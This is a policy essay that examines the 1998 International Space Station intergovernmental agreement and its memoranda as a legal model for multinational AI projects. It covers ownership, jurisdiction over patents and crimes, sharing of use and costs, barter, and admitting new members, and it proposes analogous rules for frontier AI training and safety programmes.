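# The 1998 International Space Station agreement as a legal template for joint AI research

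## What the 1998 agreement is and why it is proposed for AI

The International Space Station is a laboratory in low Earth orbit that five Partners built and run together: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada, and a group of European states that counts as one Partner. Fifteen governments signed its founding treaty, the *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* ("the Agreement"), in Washington on 29 January 1998. Four memoranda between the American space agency NASA and the Canadian, European, Japanese and Russian sides set out the details. In these texts the Partners agreed who owns each part of the station, whose law applies in it, who may use it, and how they share the costs, mostly without paying one another.

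Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested the station as a model for joint research by governments. The model appeals to them partly because few countries can pay for the most advanced AI on their own, just as few could pay for a space station, and partly because the station's members include both the United States and Russia.

### From "friends and allies" to Russia

In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan directed NASA to build a permanently crewed space station within a decade and invited America's friends and allies to join. The Soviet Union had extensive experience in human space flight, but the United States never seriously considered it as a partner, according to *Structuring Future International Cooperation*, by Cline, Finarelli and two colleagues. All four worked on the programme, from the American, Canadian and European sides. Canada, Japan and a group of European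 states signed a first agreement on 29 September 1988. NASA planned to build a working station by itself, and the other partners would add to it. They were not to supply anything on the critical path, meaning the parts needed to finish the station. NASA later waived that rule for Canada's robot arm, which it needed for assembly.

The programme was close to cancellation by June 1993, when its funding survived a House of Representatives vote by 216 to 215, according to Logsdon and Millar (2001) in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*. The Clinton administration hoped that Russian hardware and experience would make the station cheaper. It also wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers in civilian work while states with missile programmes were trying to hire them, and to give Russian firms a reason to respect missile export controls. The existing partners invited Russia to join on 6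 December 1993, and Russia accepted eleven days later. In the 1994 House vote, the station won by more than a hundred votes.

Adding Russia to the legal texts took far longer. The 1988 agreement had no procedure for admitting a new partner. Russian negotiators asked for changes, and once the text was open to revision, the other partners did too. The negotiators had hoped to make minimal changes, but Cline and colleagues recall that the work became a complete renegotiation and lasted about as long as the original one.

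Even then the Agreement took legal effect slowly. It required ratification by Japan, Russia and the United States, and Russia was the last of the three to ratify, on 27 March 2001. The Agreement entered into force that day for those three and Canada, according to the Dutch government's treaty record and the US State Department's official print, *Space Station* (1998). It entered into force for the European Partner on 28 June 2005. Europe needed four ratifications, which it had by February 2000, and a formal notification from the chair of the European Space Agency's council, so the delay was presumably in the notification. Belgium followed in 2006. The Dutch record shows a British signature but no British ratification.

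The Partners launched the first part of the station in November 1998 without waiting for any of this, and crews were living aboard by the end of 2000. The American print also contains a separate Arrangement, which was signed on the same day as the Agreement and took effect immediately.

### Three layers and a wheel

The Agreement, the top layer of three, is a treaty between governments that records their political commitment and main obligations. The second layer is the four memoranda, each between NASA and one other partner. NASA signed the Japanese one on 24 February 1998 and the other three on the same day as the Agreement, according to UNOOSA, the United Nations office for outer space affairs. The third layer is the implementing arrangements, which NASA and one or more of the other agencies conclude to settle practical matters as they arise.

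Article 4 makes the four memoranda subject to the Agreement and the implementing arrangements subject to the memoranda, so the higher text prevails in a conflict. It also provides that if a memorandum contains a right or duty that a third agency has accepted, the two signatories cannot amend that provision without the third agency's written consent. Canada, for instance, can rely on a promise in the memorandum between NASA and the European Space Agency, which it never signed. Under Article 2, the Partners also remain bound by the earlier United Nations space treaties, apart from one exception concerning liability.

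The layers make some changes faster. Amending the body of the Agreement requires ratification in every member state, but changing its Annex, which lists the hardware, requires only the governments' written agreement, and the lower layers can be changed faster still. In April 2001 Russia used a spare seat on one of its Soyuz capsules to fly an American private citizen who had paid for the trip. The negotiators had not foreseen paying visitors, and the Partners quarrelled in public over the conditions for the flight. They then wrote common criteria for choosing and training crew members and published them in January 2002, without amending the treaty. Cline and colleagues conclude that negotiators should define a process for handling change, because they will not predict the changes themselves. That seems right for AI too. Quantities of hardware and lists of models belong in the bottom layer,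 because the chips and models in use may be obsolete before a parliament has finished considering the treaty.

During the talks, the negotiators pictured the structure as a wheel, with the United States as the hub, the memoranda as the spokes, and the Agreement as the rim that held the Partners together. The arrangement suited NASA, which had started the programme and had the most money in it, because it could negotiate the details with one partner at a time. It also helped the other partners, who could raise awkward matters with NASA in private and form coalitions against the American position when all the governments negotiated the Agreement.

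The Annex lists what each Partner agreed to provide. These contributions include infrastructure elements, which keep the station running and supply resources such as power, and user elements, where research happens. Every Partner also provides ground facilities.

| Partner | Infrastructure elements | User elements | Other flight elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Several, including a habitation module | Laboratory modules; mountings for outside experiments | Supply craft |
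| Russia | Service and other modules | Research modules; mountings for outside experiments | Craft to supply the station and raise its orbit |
| Japan | None | The Japanese Experiment Module, with an exposed platform and logistics modules | Supply craft |
| Europe | None | A pressurised laboratory | Craft to supply the station and raise its orbit |
| Canada | The Mobile Servicing Center, a robotic system | None | A second robot for finer work |

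A Partner that supplies hardware gains a share in managing the station and the right to use it, in percentages set by the memoranda. The table also shows how far the programme had moved from Reagan's plan. Russia ended up on the critical path despite repeated attempts by members of Congress to prevent it, and its negotiators used that position to press for favourable terms. Later redesigns put European and Japanese hardware on the critical path too. By the time Cline and colleagues wrote, every Partner depended on all the others.

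### Two kinds of joint AI project

Proposals for joint AI research fall into two groups, and the station's rules fit them differently.

A joint frontier project would be a multinational effort to build one of the most capable AI models. Developers make a model by training it, which means running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for such a project among "bridge powers", countries that are strong in AI but lack the scale of the United States or China.

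The first requirement is compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. The paper estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 and the European Union 5. It projects that the cost of the most expensive single training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading chip cluster from $3 billion to about $20.6 billion. These figures are rough, and the paper's notes cite a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that runs will cost $5–10 billion as early as 2026. Staffing seems to be less of an obstacle, since 87 of the hundred most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Most of the data a developer needs is public. The expensive part is material that experts have labelled by hand, which members could pay for jointly.

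They suggest that members could contribute money, compute, data or talent and receive access in proportion. They credit the idea to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. But CERN is funded by direct contributions from its member governments. The proposal is closer to the space station, where each partner provides equipment and receives a matching share of use.

NASA's central role in the station and the partners' tolerance for delay would be hard to reproduce. A partnership of middle-sized powers would have no member as dominant as NASA, and so no obvious party to sign a separate memorandum with each of the others. That arrangement would better suit an American-led scheme, such as the allied public-private partnership that Belfield (2025) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The Agreement also took more than three years to enter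 into force after it was signed. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of a leading training run grows 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a project that waited as long would face a bill about sixteen times the one its members had agreed to. A frontier AI project would therefore have to start work on signature, as the station's builders did.

A joint safety programme would study how to make AI models reliable and hard to misuse, without necessarily building the most capable ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, an "AI Safety Project". It would have substantial compute and engineering staff, recruit leading researchers, and get access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that make them. The paper cites as precedents CERN and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that a group of governments is building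 in France.

They see two main difficulties. Safety researchers who move to an international laboratory may understand the newest systems less well, because those systems are at the companies they left. Joint appointments could reduce this problem. The harder problem is that a researcher with full access to a model could copy its weights or work out how to replicate it, so companies have good reason to refuse access. Some research needs less access. For example, an outside team can test a model for dangerous abilities by sending it questions and reading the answers. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, does require the weights, though perhaps not those of the latest model. Chatham House, the London policy institute, adds that the laboratory would also have to ask for training data, and warns that without leading models of its own, it would depend on what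 companies chose to share.

Governments supplied every major part of the station, and could promise those parts because they controlled them. A safety programme's scarcest input, by contrast, belongs to private firms, which would not be parties to a treaty between states. The programme can still start small. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes Canada joining an international coalition that funds the Alignment Project, a $29-million research initiative of the UK AI Security Institute. With one national institute in the middle and others contributing to it, this already looks a little like the wheel, though the contribution is cash.

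### Who has named the station as a model

A handful of works make the comparison, and none develops it far. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) discusses a "joint AI megaproject" and gives CERN, the space station and ITER as its inspiration. The paper points out that all three include geopolitical rivals, and mentions NASA's work with Roscosmos, the Russian space agency.

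The programme's history only partly supports that point. The United States left its rival out of the 1984 invitation and invited Russia only after the Cold War, when the Russian space industry was short of money and Washington wanted to keep it from collapsing. Leon Fuerth, one of the architects of the invitation, described the aim to Logsdon and Millar's workshop as a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble". China's AI industry is not in similar trouble today. The station is better evidence that a partnership can survive a later quarrel. NASA and Roscosmos have continued to operate it together since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, whereas CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status within weeks of the invasion. Mutual dependence probably explains much of the difference, and an AI project would have to create that dependence deliberately.

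In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage briefly mentions the station alongside ITER and the satellite organisation Intelsat. He sketches a single civilian project in which countries and companies would first build secure chips and data centres, then work on safety, and only then scale up their models. He concedes that the idea has a low "policy readiness level" and that it remains open which countries would take part, what they would get for it, how they would make decisions, and how they would commercialise the results. The Agreement and its memoranda contain worked answers to most of these questions, which is a better reason to study them than the station's value as a symbol of cooperation. The proposal for a *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* also mentions the station, but its preferred model is the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international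 control of atomic energy.

Other proposals for joint AI projects draw on different models. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, Airbus, ITER, Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. The legal chapter of CFG's *Building CERN for AI* provisionally favours a Joint Undertaking, a type of body under European Union law. That would work for a European project, but it is not an obvious fit for one in which the United States or China is an equal member.

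Proposals for cooperation between the United States and China involve much less than a shared facility. In ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro recommends joint safety research, incident reporting and adversarial testing without any shared laws, and compares this to American and Soviet work on nuclear safety. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) supports "AI safety in parallel", an approach he calls modest and pragmatic. Researchers from the two countries are still in contact. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a meeting between them at Fudan University in March 2026, when their governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. For now, a joint safety programme is therefore more likely than a shared facility to include both countries.

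A search found no proposal that applies the Agreement to AI clause by clause, even in the recent work on joint laboratories and US–China cooperation. The legal comparison in the following sections is therefore original reasoning based on the treaty's text and the station's record.

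## Settling ownership, jurisdiction, inventions and crimes

The drafters of a joint project have to settle early on who owns what and whose law applies. Which law applied in orbit was an open question, because no country has territory there and a government can normally enforce its law only on its own soil and in its airspace. Farand (1999), writing from the legal department of the European Space Agency (ESA), explained in *Legal Environment for the Exploitation of the International Space Station (ISS)* that the member states linked each module and each person aboard to an existing national legal system instead of writing a new body of law for the station.

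### Each Partner keeps what it provides

Under the United Nations space treaties, a state that launches an object registers it, and the registering state has jurisdiction and control over it. The negotiators chose to have each partner register its own hardware rather than treat the whole station as one object. Aoki (2014), in *Analysis of the Legal Instruments Operating the ISS*, lists the other options discussed in the 1980s, which were registration by the United States, by all the partners jointly, or by an international organisation. Aoki thinks the chosen system has worked well enough, but that a different one might suit another project better.

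Under Article 5 of the Agreement, each Partner registers the elements it provides and has jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals anywhere on the station. Japan and Canada can therefore both claim jurisdiction over a Canadian working in the Japanese laboratory. Later articles set out which claim prevails for patents and for crimes.

Article 6 makes each Partner the owner of the elements it provides. A user's equipment still belongs to the user when it is installed in someone else's module. A Partner may sell a module to another Partner after notifying the rest, but it needs the other Partners' agreement before selling to an outside state or a company under that state's jurisdiction. Owning or registering a module does not imply ownership of the data or materials produced in it.

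Europe's position is more awkward because ESA, which registers and owns the European laboratory on behalf of its member states, is not a state and has no criminal code or patent law of its own. Zhukov (1999), in *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station*, counted eleven national jurisdictions over the laboratory as a result. Governments that pool ownership in an organisation still need some country's law to govern what happens inside a shared facility.

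For AI, these rules suit assets that stay separate, such as a data centre, a labelled dataset or a testing tool. As with a station module, the members could list each asset in an annex with its owner, and a member that left could take its own assets away. A joint safety programme would consist mostly of such assets. The rule on users' equipment would also reassure companies, since a developer that lent a model for testing would still own it wherever the testers ran it. The rule on sales covers only changes of owner. Copying a model's weights does not change who owns the original, so an AI agreement would also have to require consent for copying and access.

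### Who would own a jointly trained model

Partners cannot divide a jointly trained model into the parts each contributed. During training, software repeatedly compares the model's output with the data and adjusts the weights, usually nearly all of them at every step. If France supplied the chips, Japan the data and Canada the engineers, nobody could identify which weights were French, Japanese or Canadian. Article 6 would settle who owned the chips and the dataset, but not who owned the model.

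The station's Partners can tolerate that gap because the modules are the expensive part and the agencies can negotiate over results one experiment at a time. Members of a joint frontier AI project could not tolerate it as easily, because they are paying for the result.

The agreement would have to specify who may run the model, modify it, license it to others and release it to the public. Calling the model "joint property" would not settle these questions, because national laws give co-owners different powers. An American co-owner of a patent, for example, may license it without asking the other owners, while a British one needs their consent. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights at all, since a machine computes them.

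A joint AI research agreement could follow the station's and let each member own its sites and whatever its staff produce there, with licences for the others. The 1998 Agreement creates no organisation with its own property or employees. The Partners work through the space agencies they already had, which saved the governments from founding an institution and let each keep control of its budget and contractors. The same approach would suit a safety programme in which a British institute ran one set of experiments and a Canadian institute another.

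The alternative is a common legal entity that owns the model, employs the engineers, buys the chips and licenses the model to the members. This seems the better choice for a single frontier model, because somebody has to be able to sue anyone who steals the model and to refuse a member that asks for a copy it has no right to. ESA's ownership of the station's European laboratory is a small precedent. Like ESA, the entity would have no courts or police, so the members would also have to choose a country whose law protected the weights.

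### Foreign law in a data centre

On Earth, a data centre's location partly settles which law applies, because the host country's law covers it from the start. For partners to have the jurisdiction that registration gives them on the space station, the host has to give up some of its authority.

Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on a version of this, known as a data embassy, in 2017. Estonia wanted copies of its state registers abroad in case an attack destroyed or captured the originals. Luxembourg offered space in a government data centre with protection modelled on that of an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search the Estonian premises without Estonia's consent. The building remains Luxembourg's territory, and the arrangement covers only Estonia's own records and systems.

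Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, went further. Under the draft, a foreign government could run a data centre on Saudi soil for its own use, with immunities set by treaty. A private operator could run one under a foreign state's law if that state agreed. A provider could also host customers' data under the law of a foreign country that the Saudi government had approved. The provisions for private firms come closest to registration, because they would apply a chosen country's law to equipment or data that the country's government does not own.

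A joint frontier project might use such a law to put chips where electricity is cheap while keeping them under the law of the member that paid for them. But the guest would still depend on the host for power, network connections and guards. If the host seized the chips, the guest would have grounds for a legal complaint but would no longer have the chips. The members would do better to keep the weights in a country they all trust, and to use data embassies for work they could tolerate losing.

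### Inventions

A patent has effect only in the country that grants it, and some countries also restrict where an inventor may apply first. For purposes of intellectual property law, Article 21 therefore treats an activity in a module as occurring only in the territory of the state that registered the module, regardless of who took part. Because ESA registered the European laboratory, any European member state may treat an activity there as occurring in its own territory.

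National statutes have to match the agreement. In *Public Law 101-580* (1990), the U.S. Congress amended American patent law so that an invention made on an American space object counts as made in the United States. The text in Justia's *Inventions in outer space* (2020) makes an exception for objects on a foreign register, so by default American patent law does not apply to an American experiment in the Japanese laboratory.

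If a Japanese researcher working in the European laboratory invents a way to make a new alloy, Japan does not count the invention as made in Japan, but Germany and Italy may each count it as made in their own territory.

The researcher now wants to apply for a patent in Japan. Some countries make inventors ask permission before they file abroad, so that the government can keep militarily sensitive inventions secret. Germany may not use such a law to block or delay the Japanese application, because the researcher is neither a national nor a resident of Germany. This protection applies only if Japan has its own system for keeping classified patent applications secret. If the researcher files first in Japan, Japan may still impose secrecy on the application.

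Overlapping territory could also lead to more than one lawsuit over the same act. Suppose equipment in the same laboratory infringes a patent that one company holds in both Germany and Italy. Each country may treat the infringement as having happened on its own territory, so the company could sue in both, but Article 21 bars it from recovering damages twice for the same act. If different owners sue in different countries, the court with the later case may pause it until the earlier one ends. A licence that is enforceable in any one of the European states also protects its holder in the others.

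Ownership of the alloy process depends on the researcher's employment contract and on the terms between the agencies and whoever sponsored the experiment, not on these rules. *Implementation of Intellectual Property Law on the International Space Station* (Mannix, 2002), from NASA's legal office, describes a harder case in which a Canadian astronaut makes an invention in the Japanese module while running an American company's experiment. Japanese patent law applies, and the astronaut may have rights as the inventor.

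A company can reduce that risk by scripting every step, which leaves the astronaut no room to invent anything. NASA had worked this way on the Space Shuttle, and no American astronaut had obtained a patent for an invention made aboard it. For the station, NASA negotiated separate clauses on data and inventions for each activity. Farand called the rules in Article 21 "essentially procedural", and assumed that researchers would make most inventions on the ground, from data or samples returned from orbit, so ordinary national law would apply to them.

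In a joint AI project, people would do much of the inventing in offices in known countries. Training is harder to assign to one country, because engineers can spread a run over data centres in several countries, each of which processes different batches of data and exchanges its adjustments to the weights with the others. The activity then occurs in all of those countries at once, so registering each site would not identify a single country. The members could agree to treat the whole run as having taken place in one country, but they would need legislation to make this effective, because a patent holder outside the project could otherwise sue wherever part of the run took place.

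The European provisions may be more useful here than the main rule, because their drafters faced the same problem of one activity with several possible locations. A frontier project could adopt the bar on double recovery and the mutual recognition of licences. A company licensed to use the model in one member state could then use it in all of them.

A developer that keeps its weights secret may never apply for a patent, because patent offices publish applications. It relies instead on trade-secret law, which generally protects information only while the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Article 21 of the Agreement probably covers trade secrets, because it uses the broad definition of intellectual property in a 1967 convention, which includes protection against unfair competition. However, a rule about where a theft took place does little to prevent theft. The Agreement's rules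 on marking confidential data are closer to what a frontier project needs. The Partners' promise not to sue one another does not cover intellectual property claims, so under the same terms, a member of a joint AI project could still take another to court for misusing the weights.

Research by AI models raises a further difficulty, because American and British courts have held that only a human can be an inventor in patent law. The rule on place would still work for results that a model produced, since it depends on where the activity happened. But ownership clauses usually start from the inventor's contract, and a model has no contract. The members would have to assign such results directly, for example to the member that ordered the work.

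A joint AI safety programme that published its findings could manage with fewer rules on inventions than the space station agreement contains. It would still benefit from the agreement's limit on secrecy orders, which would keep a host government from using one to block a visiting researcher's patent application in another country. That limit covers only patent applications, so the host could still use export controls or classification to hold back a paper.

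### Crimes

Article 22 gives the suspect's own country the first chance to prosecute. If the act threatens the life or safety of another state's national, or takes place in or damages another state's module, that state may ask for consultations, and the suspect's country must take part. The affected state may then prosecute if, within 90 days of the consultation or another agreed period, the suspect's country either consents or fails to give an assurance that it will submit the case to its own prosecutors. If one Partner asks another for extradition and they have no extradition treaty, the second may use the Agreement as the legal basis.

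Canada passed the *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). If a Canadian crew member commits a serious offence on the station or on the way to or from it, Canada's Criminal Code treats the offence as having happened in Canada. Canada's attorney general must approve such charges (Library of Congress, 2022). The Code applies the same rule to other Partners' crew members if they threaten a Canadian's life or security, or if they commit a serious offence on a Canadian element or damage one (Government of Canada, 2012).

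The 1988 agreement was more favourable to the United States than the 1998 agreement. Under the text in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen (1989), each state could prosecute crimes in its own modules and crimes by its own nationals. The United States could also prosecute a foreigner for misconduct in a foreign module if it endangered the station or the crew. The United States first had to consult the suspect's state, and could go to trial only if that state agreed or gave no assurance that it would prosecute on comparable charges.

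Ratner (1999), in *Establishing the Extraterrestrial*, argued that this extra American power had no basis in the accepted principles of international jurisdiction, and linked its removal to Russia's arrival as a partner of similar weight. Ratner also presented consultation as new in 1998, but the 1988 text already required it. The required assurance did become weaker, since the suspect's state can now keep the case by promising to submit it to its own authorities, without promising comparable charges. Aoki does not regard the 1998 rule as settled practice, though it may appeal to a large group of states that do not know one another's legal systems well.

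Zhukov thought in 1999 that careful crew selection made crime on the station rather unlikely. Twenty years later, the estranged spouse of an American astronaut told investigators that the astronaut had guessed a password and looked into the spouse's bank account from the station. *Woman pleads guilty to falsely claiming astronaut ex committed crime in space*, from CBS News, describes this as the first allegation of a crime committed in space.

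The allegation was false. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, in *Far Out* (2025), the accuser had given the astronaut access to bank records since at least 2015, and both had used the account until the accuser changed the login details in January 2019. The accuser pleaded guilty to lying to law enforcement. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 a court imposed three months in prison, two years of supervised release and $210,000 in restitution. Both people were American, so the case did not test the 90-day procedure.

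On Earth, the host country can already prosecute a researcher who commits a crime in its data centre. Adopting Article 22 would take away the host's right to prosecute first. Governments accept this for some offences by visiting soldiers. Under NATO's 1951 status of forces agreement, the country that sends the troops has the first right to prosecute offences they commit on duty, while the host has the first right to prosecute most others.

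A frontier AI project should be wary of applying Article 22 to the theft of model weights, the crime it has most reason to fear. If an engineer copied the weights for their own government, that government could keep the case by promising to submit it to its own prosecutors. For this offence, the host state should have the first right to prosecute, after consulting the suspect's state.

Canada's approach is more useful because a thief may never enter the data centre. The thief could log in from another country whose law punishes the theft of its own state secrets but not the theft of a foreign project's secrets. If every member treated a serious offence against the project's systems as having happened on its own territory, any member that caught the thief could prosecute. The extradition clause would help for the same reason. A small safety programme that handled little secret material could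 leave all of this to the host's ordinary law.

Article 22 also assumes that the suspect has a nationality. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, has no nationality, and no criminal court can try it. If an agent in a joint project broke into an outside company's network, prosecutors would look for a person who had ordered the intrusion or recklessly allowed it. They might find only staff from several countries who had trained the agent, set its permissions and given it a task, all without the necessary intent.

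Registration is a better starting point for this problem. A space object has no nationality in the human sense either, but registration connects it to a state with the power to control it. A joint AI project could keep a register of agents and make one member responsible for monitoring each agent, stopping it if necessary and giving its activity logs to investigators. Each entry would have to describe a particular agent in use, including its operator and permissions, because members might run thousands of copies of one model for different purposes. The register would not make anyone criminally liable, but if an agent attacked a company's network, the company would know which government to approach.

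## Dividing contributions, use and costs

A Partner that owns a laboratory on the station may have to share its use with other Partners. Europe and Japan built laboratories, but other Partners supplied most of the electricity, repairs and crew needed to run them. Under Article 9 of the Agreement, in the text published by the Government of Canada, Partners that provide infrastructure receive a fixed share of the use of certain laboratories in exchange, and the Partner that built the laboratory keeps the rest.

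### Shares of space, power and cost

Under NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding*, Europe keeps 51 per cent of the experiment space in its laboratory, NASA gets 46.7 per cent and Canada 2.3 per cent. Japan has the same terms for its own laboratory.

| Partner | Share of its own laboratories | Share of other Partners' laboratories | Share of power, crew time and common costs outside the Russian part |
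|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.7% | 46.7% of the European and Japanese ones | 76.6% |
| Japan | 51% | None | 12.8% |
| Europe | 51% | None | 8.3% |
| Canada | Has none | Equivalent of 2.3% of the American, European and Japanese ones | 2.3% |
| Russia | 100% | None | Separate rule |

NASA receives its 46.7 per cent share in return for providing infrastructure and for managing and integrating the whole station. The memorandum does not show how the negotiators derived that figure from those contributions. The 51 per cent share looks like a political choice, since it leaves the builder with a bare majority of its own laboratory.

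The Partners first set aside the power and crew time needed to keep the station running, then divide the rest according to the last column of the table. Each share belongs to the Partner rather than to its laboratory, so Europe can use its power for an experiment in the American module. Every Partner chooses its own users and submits a plan five years ahead. Approval is automatic if the plan stays within the Partner's share and does not conflict with another Partner's plan. A Partner that needs more can barter for it or buy it.

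The same four percentages divide the common operations costs, which include the control centres, joint planning, and the transport of crew and supplies. Each Partner pays to maintain its own modules and run its own experiments, and none may charge the others for developing its modules. The programme's managers set a ceiling on the common costs and review it every year. If Europe falls behind, the debt remains Europe's and does not pass to NASA. The Partners would then meet to decide what to do, and could reduce Europe's share of the station.

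The link between use and running costs came from experience with Spacelab, a laboratory that Europe had earlier built to fly inside the Space Shuttle. Cline and colleagues recall learning from it that a partner needs a stake in operating a facility as well as in building it.

### Why Russia keeps what it brings

The formula dates from plans for a station on which NASA would provide nearly all the common services and the other partners would owe it a share of the cost. Russia did not fit this arrangement because it brought its own living quarters, power, supply craft and control centre. The negotiators tried and failed to put a value on these contributions. Russia was only just leaving a planned economy, so its prices were a poor guide to value, and it had almost no cash to pay a bill.

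Russia's contributions fall under a separate rule, known as "keep what you bring". Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* between NASA and the Russian Space Agency, Russia keeps all of its laboratories and the power it generates, apart from some specific exchanges with NASA. It covers its share of the common costs by performing services. The time of the planned crew of seven was divided in the same way, with Russia having the time of three people and the other four Partners sharing the time of the remaining four.

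This arrangement would suit an AI project with a member whose costs are hard to compare with the others', for instance because its government subsidises electricity or restricts the sale of chips. The member could run its own data centre, keep the use of it and provide agreed services to the rest. That may be enough for a joint safety programme split between national institutes. But a frontier training run needs its chips to work together, so a member that kept its chips to itself would contribute nothing to the run.

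### Barter in place of payment

Under Article 15, the Partners are to minimise the exchange of funds. Governments prefer to spend public money at home, and barter lets them do so while settling a debt abroad.

Europe needed a Shuttle flight to deliver Columbus, its laboratory. In October 1997 NASA agreed to provide the flight, and in exchange ESA agreed to supply two connecting modules, Nodes 2 and 3, along with freezers and other equipment. European companies got the work, and NASA did not have to pay for the modules from the station budget. Cline and colleagues explain that the Partners judge such exchanges by "perceived equality", which requires each side to accept that what it gives and what it gets are roughly equal, but not that they match dollar for dollar.

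That standard made the deal easier to change. ESA describes an amendment of August 2000, in which NASA asked for redesigned nodes that could take over functions of its planned habitation module. In return, NASA took over buying the American equipment for Node 3. ESA accepted a nominal loss in the exchange because the equipment seemed likely to cost much more than NASA had estimated, and NASA would now bear that risk.

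A second deal concerned the Cupola, a small observation module with windows. ESA was to build two, and NASA was to carry five European payloads on the Shuttle. In September 1999, before the agencies had signed, NASA cut the order to one but left its own obligations largely unchanged, so ESA was in its debt. They settled this in July 2002 through another amendment to the Columbus deal. NASA wanted more changes to the nodes, but it no longer needed most of the refrigerators it had ordered. This saved ESA money, because it would build a single test unit instead of nine for flight and a spare. NASA added a credit towards astronaut training and some storage lockers, and dropped its claim over the cancelled Cupola.

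The accounting was loose, but the arrangement kept the work going without either parliament having to vote money for the other side. ESA acknowledges the drawback that each agency becomes exposed to the other's delays. The memorandum scheduled the launch of Columbus for October 2002, but the Shuttle did not deliver it until February 2008.

Barter also depends on having something suitable to offer. Europe has covered its share of the common costs with cargo flights and, more recently, with service modules for Orion, NASA's spacecraft for missions to the Moon. In October 2025 ESA invited companies to carry up to 5,000 kilograms of cargo to the station by 2028. According to European Spaceflight's *ESA Strikes New Deal with NASA for Its CSOC Commitments* (2026), the requirement effectively forced ESA to admit American bidders, which would have sent European money to the United States after all.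 ESA cancelled the call in December and in January 2026 announced a revised barter with a smaller cargo requirement, under which Europe can cover part of its share with flights by new European cargo craft. Those craft have yet to fly their demonstration missions, which are due by mid-2029.

Members of an AI project could barter in much the same way. A member with cheap electricity could supply power in return for time on the chips, and another could supply medical or legal experts to label data. Because computing gets cheaper every year, a promise to deliver a million hours on today's chips in three years is worth much less than the same hours now. The contract should therefore specify an amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations, and a delivery date.

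### When a Partner runs short of money

Article 15 makes each Partner's financial obligations subject to its funding procedures and "the availability of appropriated funds". A Partner must make its best efforts to obtain the money and must warn the others of funding problems, but it does not breach the Agreement merely because its legislature refuses to approve the funds.

The United States had larger cost overruns than Europe and Canada, partly because Congress votes on NASA's budget every year. Cline and colleagues write that NASA repeatedly saved money in one year in ways that raised the total cost. Europe and Canada approved funds for several years at a time, but they also started with more realistic estimates and built simpler hardware.

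In 2001 and 2002 the United States responded to cost overruns by reducing the station's planned capabilities, over its partners' objections. It put off the rescue vehicle that a crew of seven would have needed in an emergency. The memorandum allowed the larger crew only once the American habitation module and rescue vehicle were ready. Until then the crew would stay at three, the number that one Russian Soyuz capsule could bring home.

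Research lost a disproportionate share of the crew's time, because upkeep comes first and takes nearly as many hours with a smaller crew. NASA and Russia were to split the remaining time equally until they agreed on allocations for the others. Even a guaranteed percentage would have provided little time when the total was small. If four Partners have 100 hours a week for research, Europe's 8.3 per cent is more than eight hours, but it falls to 50 minutes if they have only ten. The station did not have a permanent crew of six until 2009, and the negotiators had left open how to divide the places in a crew of that size.

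ESA had supplied hardware, software and engineers for the X-38, the prototype of the rescue vehicle, and hoped to follow this with a barter deal on the vehicle itself. On 12 August 2002, NASA told ESA that it had ended the X-38 programme.

The Partners could reduce the share of a member that failed to do its part, but they could hardly use this penalty against the member that supplied most of the power and transport. Members of an AI campus would face the same problem if the host stopped paying for electricity. A frontier project would be safer if it collected the full cost of a training run before starting, in cash or installed equipment, so that a budget vote halfway through could not stop the run. A safety programme can lose one member's contribution and continue with fewer experiments.

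### Admitting newcomers when the shares are taken

The percentages already add up to 100, so a new Partner's share of the common resources would have to come from an existing Partner. Cline and colleagues give this as a reason why countries cannot simply join. The Agreement is open only to other ESA member states, which may join as part of the European Partner. Any other country can take part through a sponsor that gives up some of its own allocation, as Brazil did through NASA, but all the Partners must agree to its use of a laboratory.

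Russia could join in the 1990s partly because it brought its own electrical power and living space and left the other partners' shares relative to one another unchanged. An AI project could admit all new members on these terms. A data centre is easier to enlarge than a space station, and a new member that brings chips and the electricity to run them reduces the existing members' percentages but not their number of chips. Countries that cannot afford this could join through a sponsor. Abecassis and colleagues' "bridge powers" would need such a rule from the start, since a group of middle-sized countries will probably want to add members.

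### A hypothetical campus with 10,000 chips

Suppose Japan installs 10,000 AI chips on a campus in the United States. The United States supplies power and security and manages the site, and Canada maintains the network. Under the station's formula, Japan would keep the use of 5,100 chips, the United States would get 4,670 and Canada 230.

Now suppose that the United States and Europe each install 10,000 chips there too, that the campus has exactly enough power for all 30,000, and that common costs are $100 million a year. Applying the station's other percentages gives the following result.

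| Member | Chips it may use | Chips its share of the power can run | Share of the yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19,110 | 22,980 | $76.6 million |
| Japan | 5,100 | 3,840 | $12.8 million |
| Europe | 5,100 | 2,490 | $8.3 million |
| Canada | 690 | 690 | $2.3 million |

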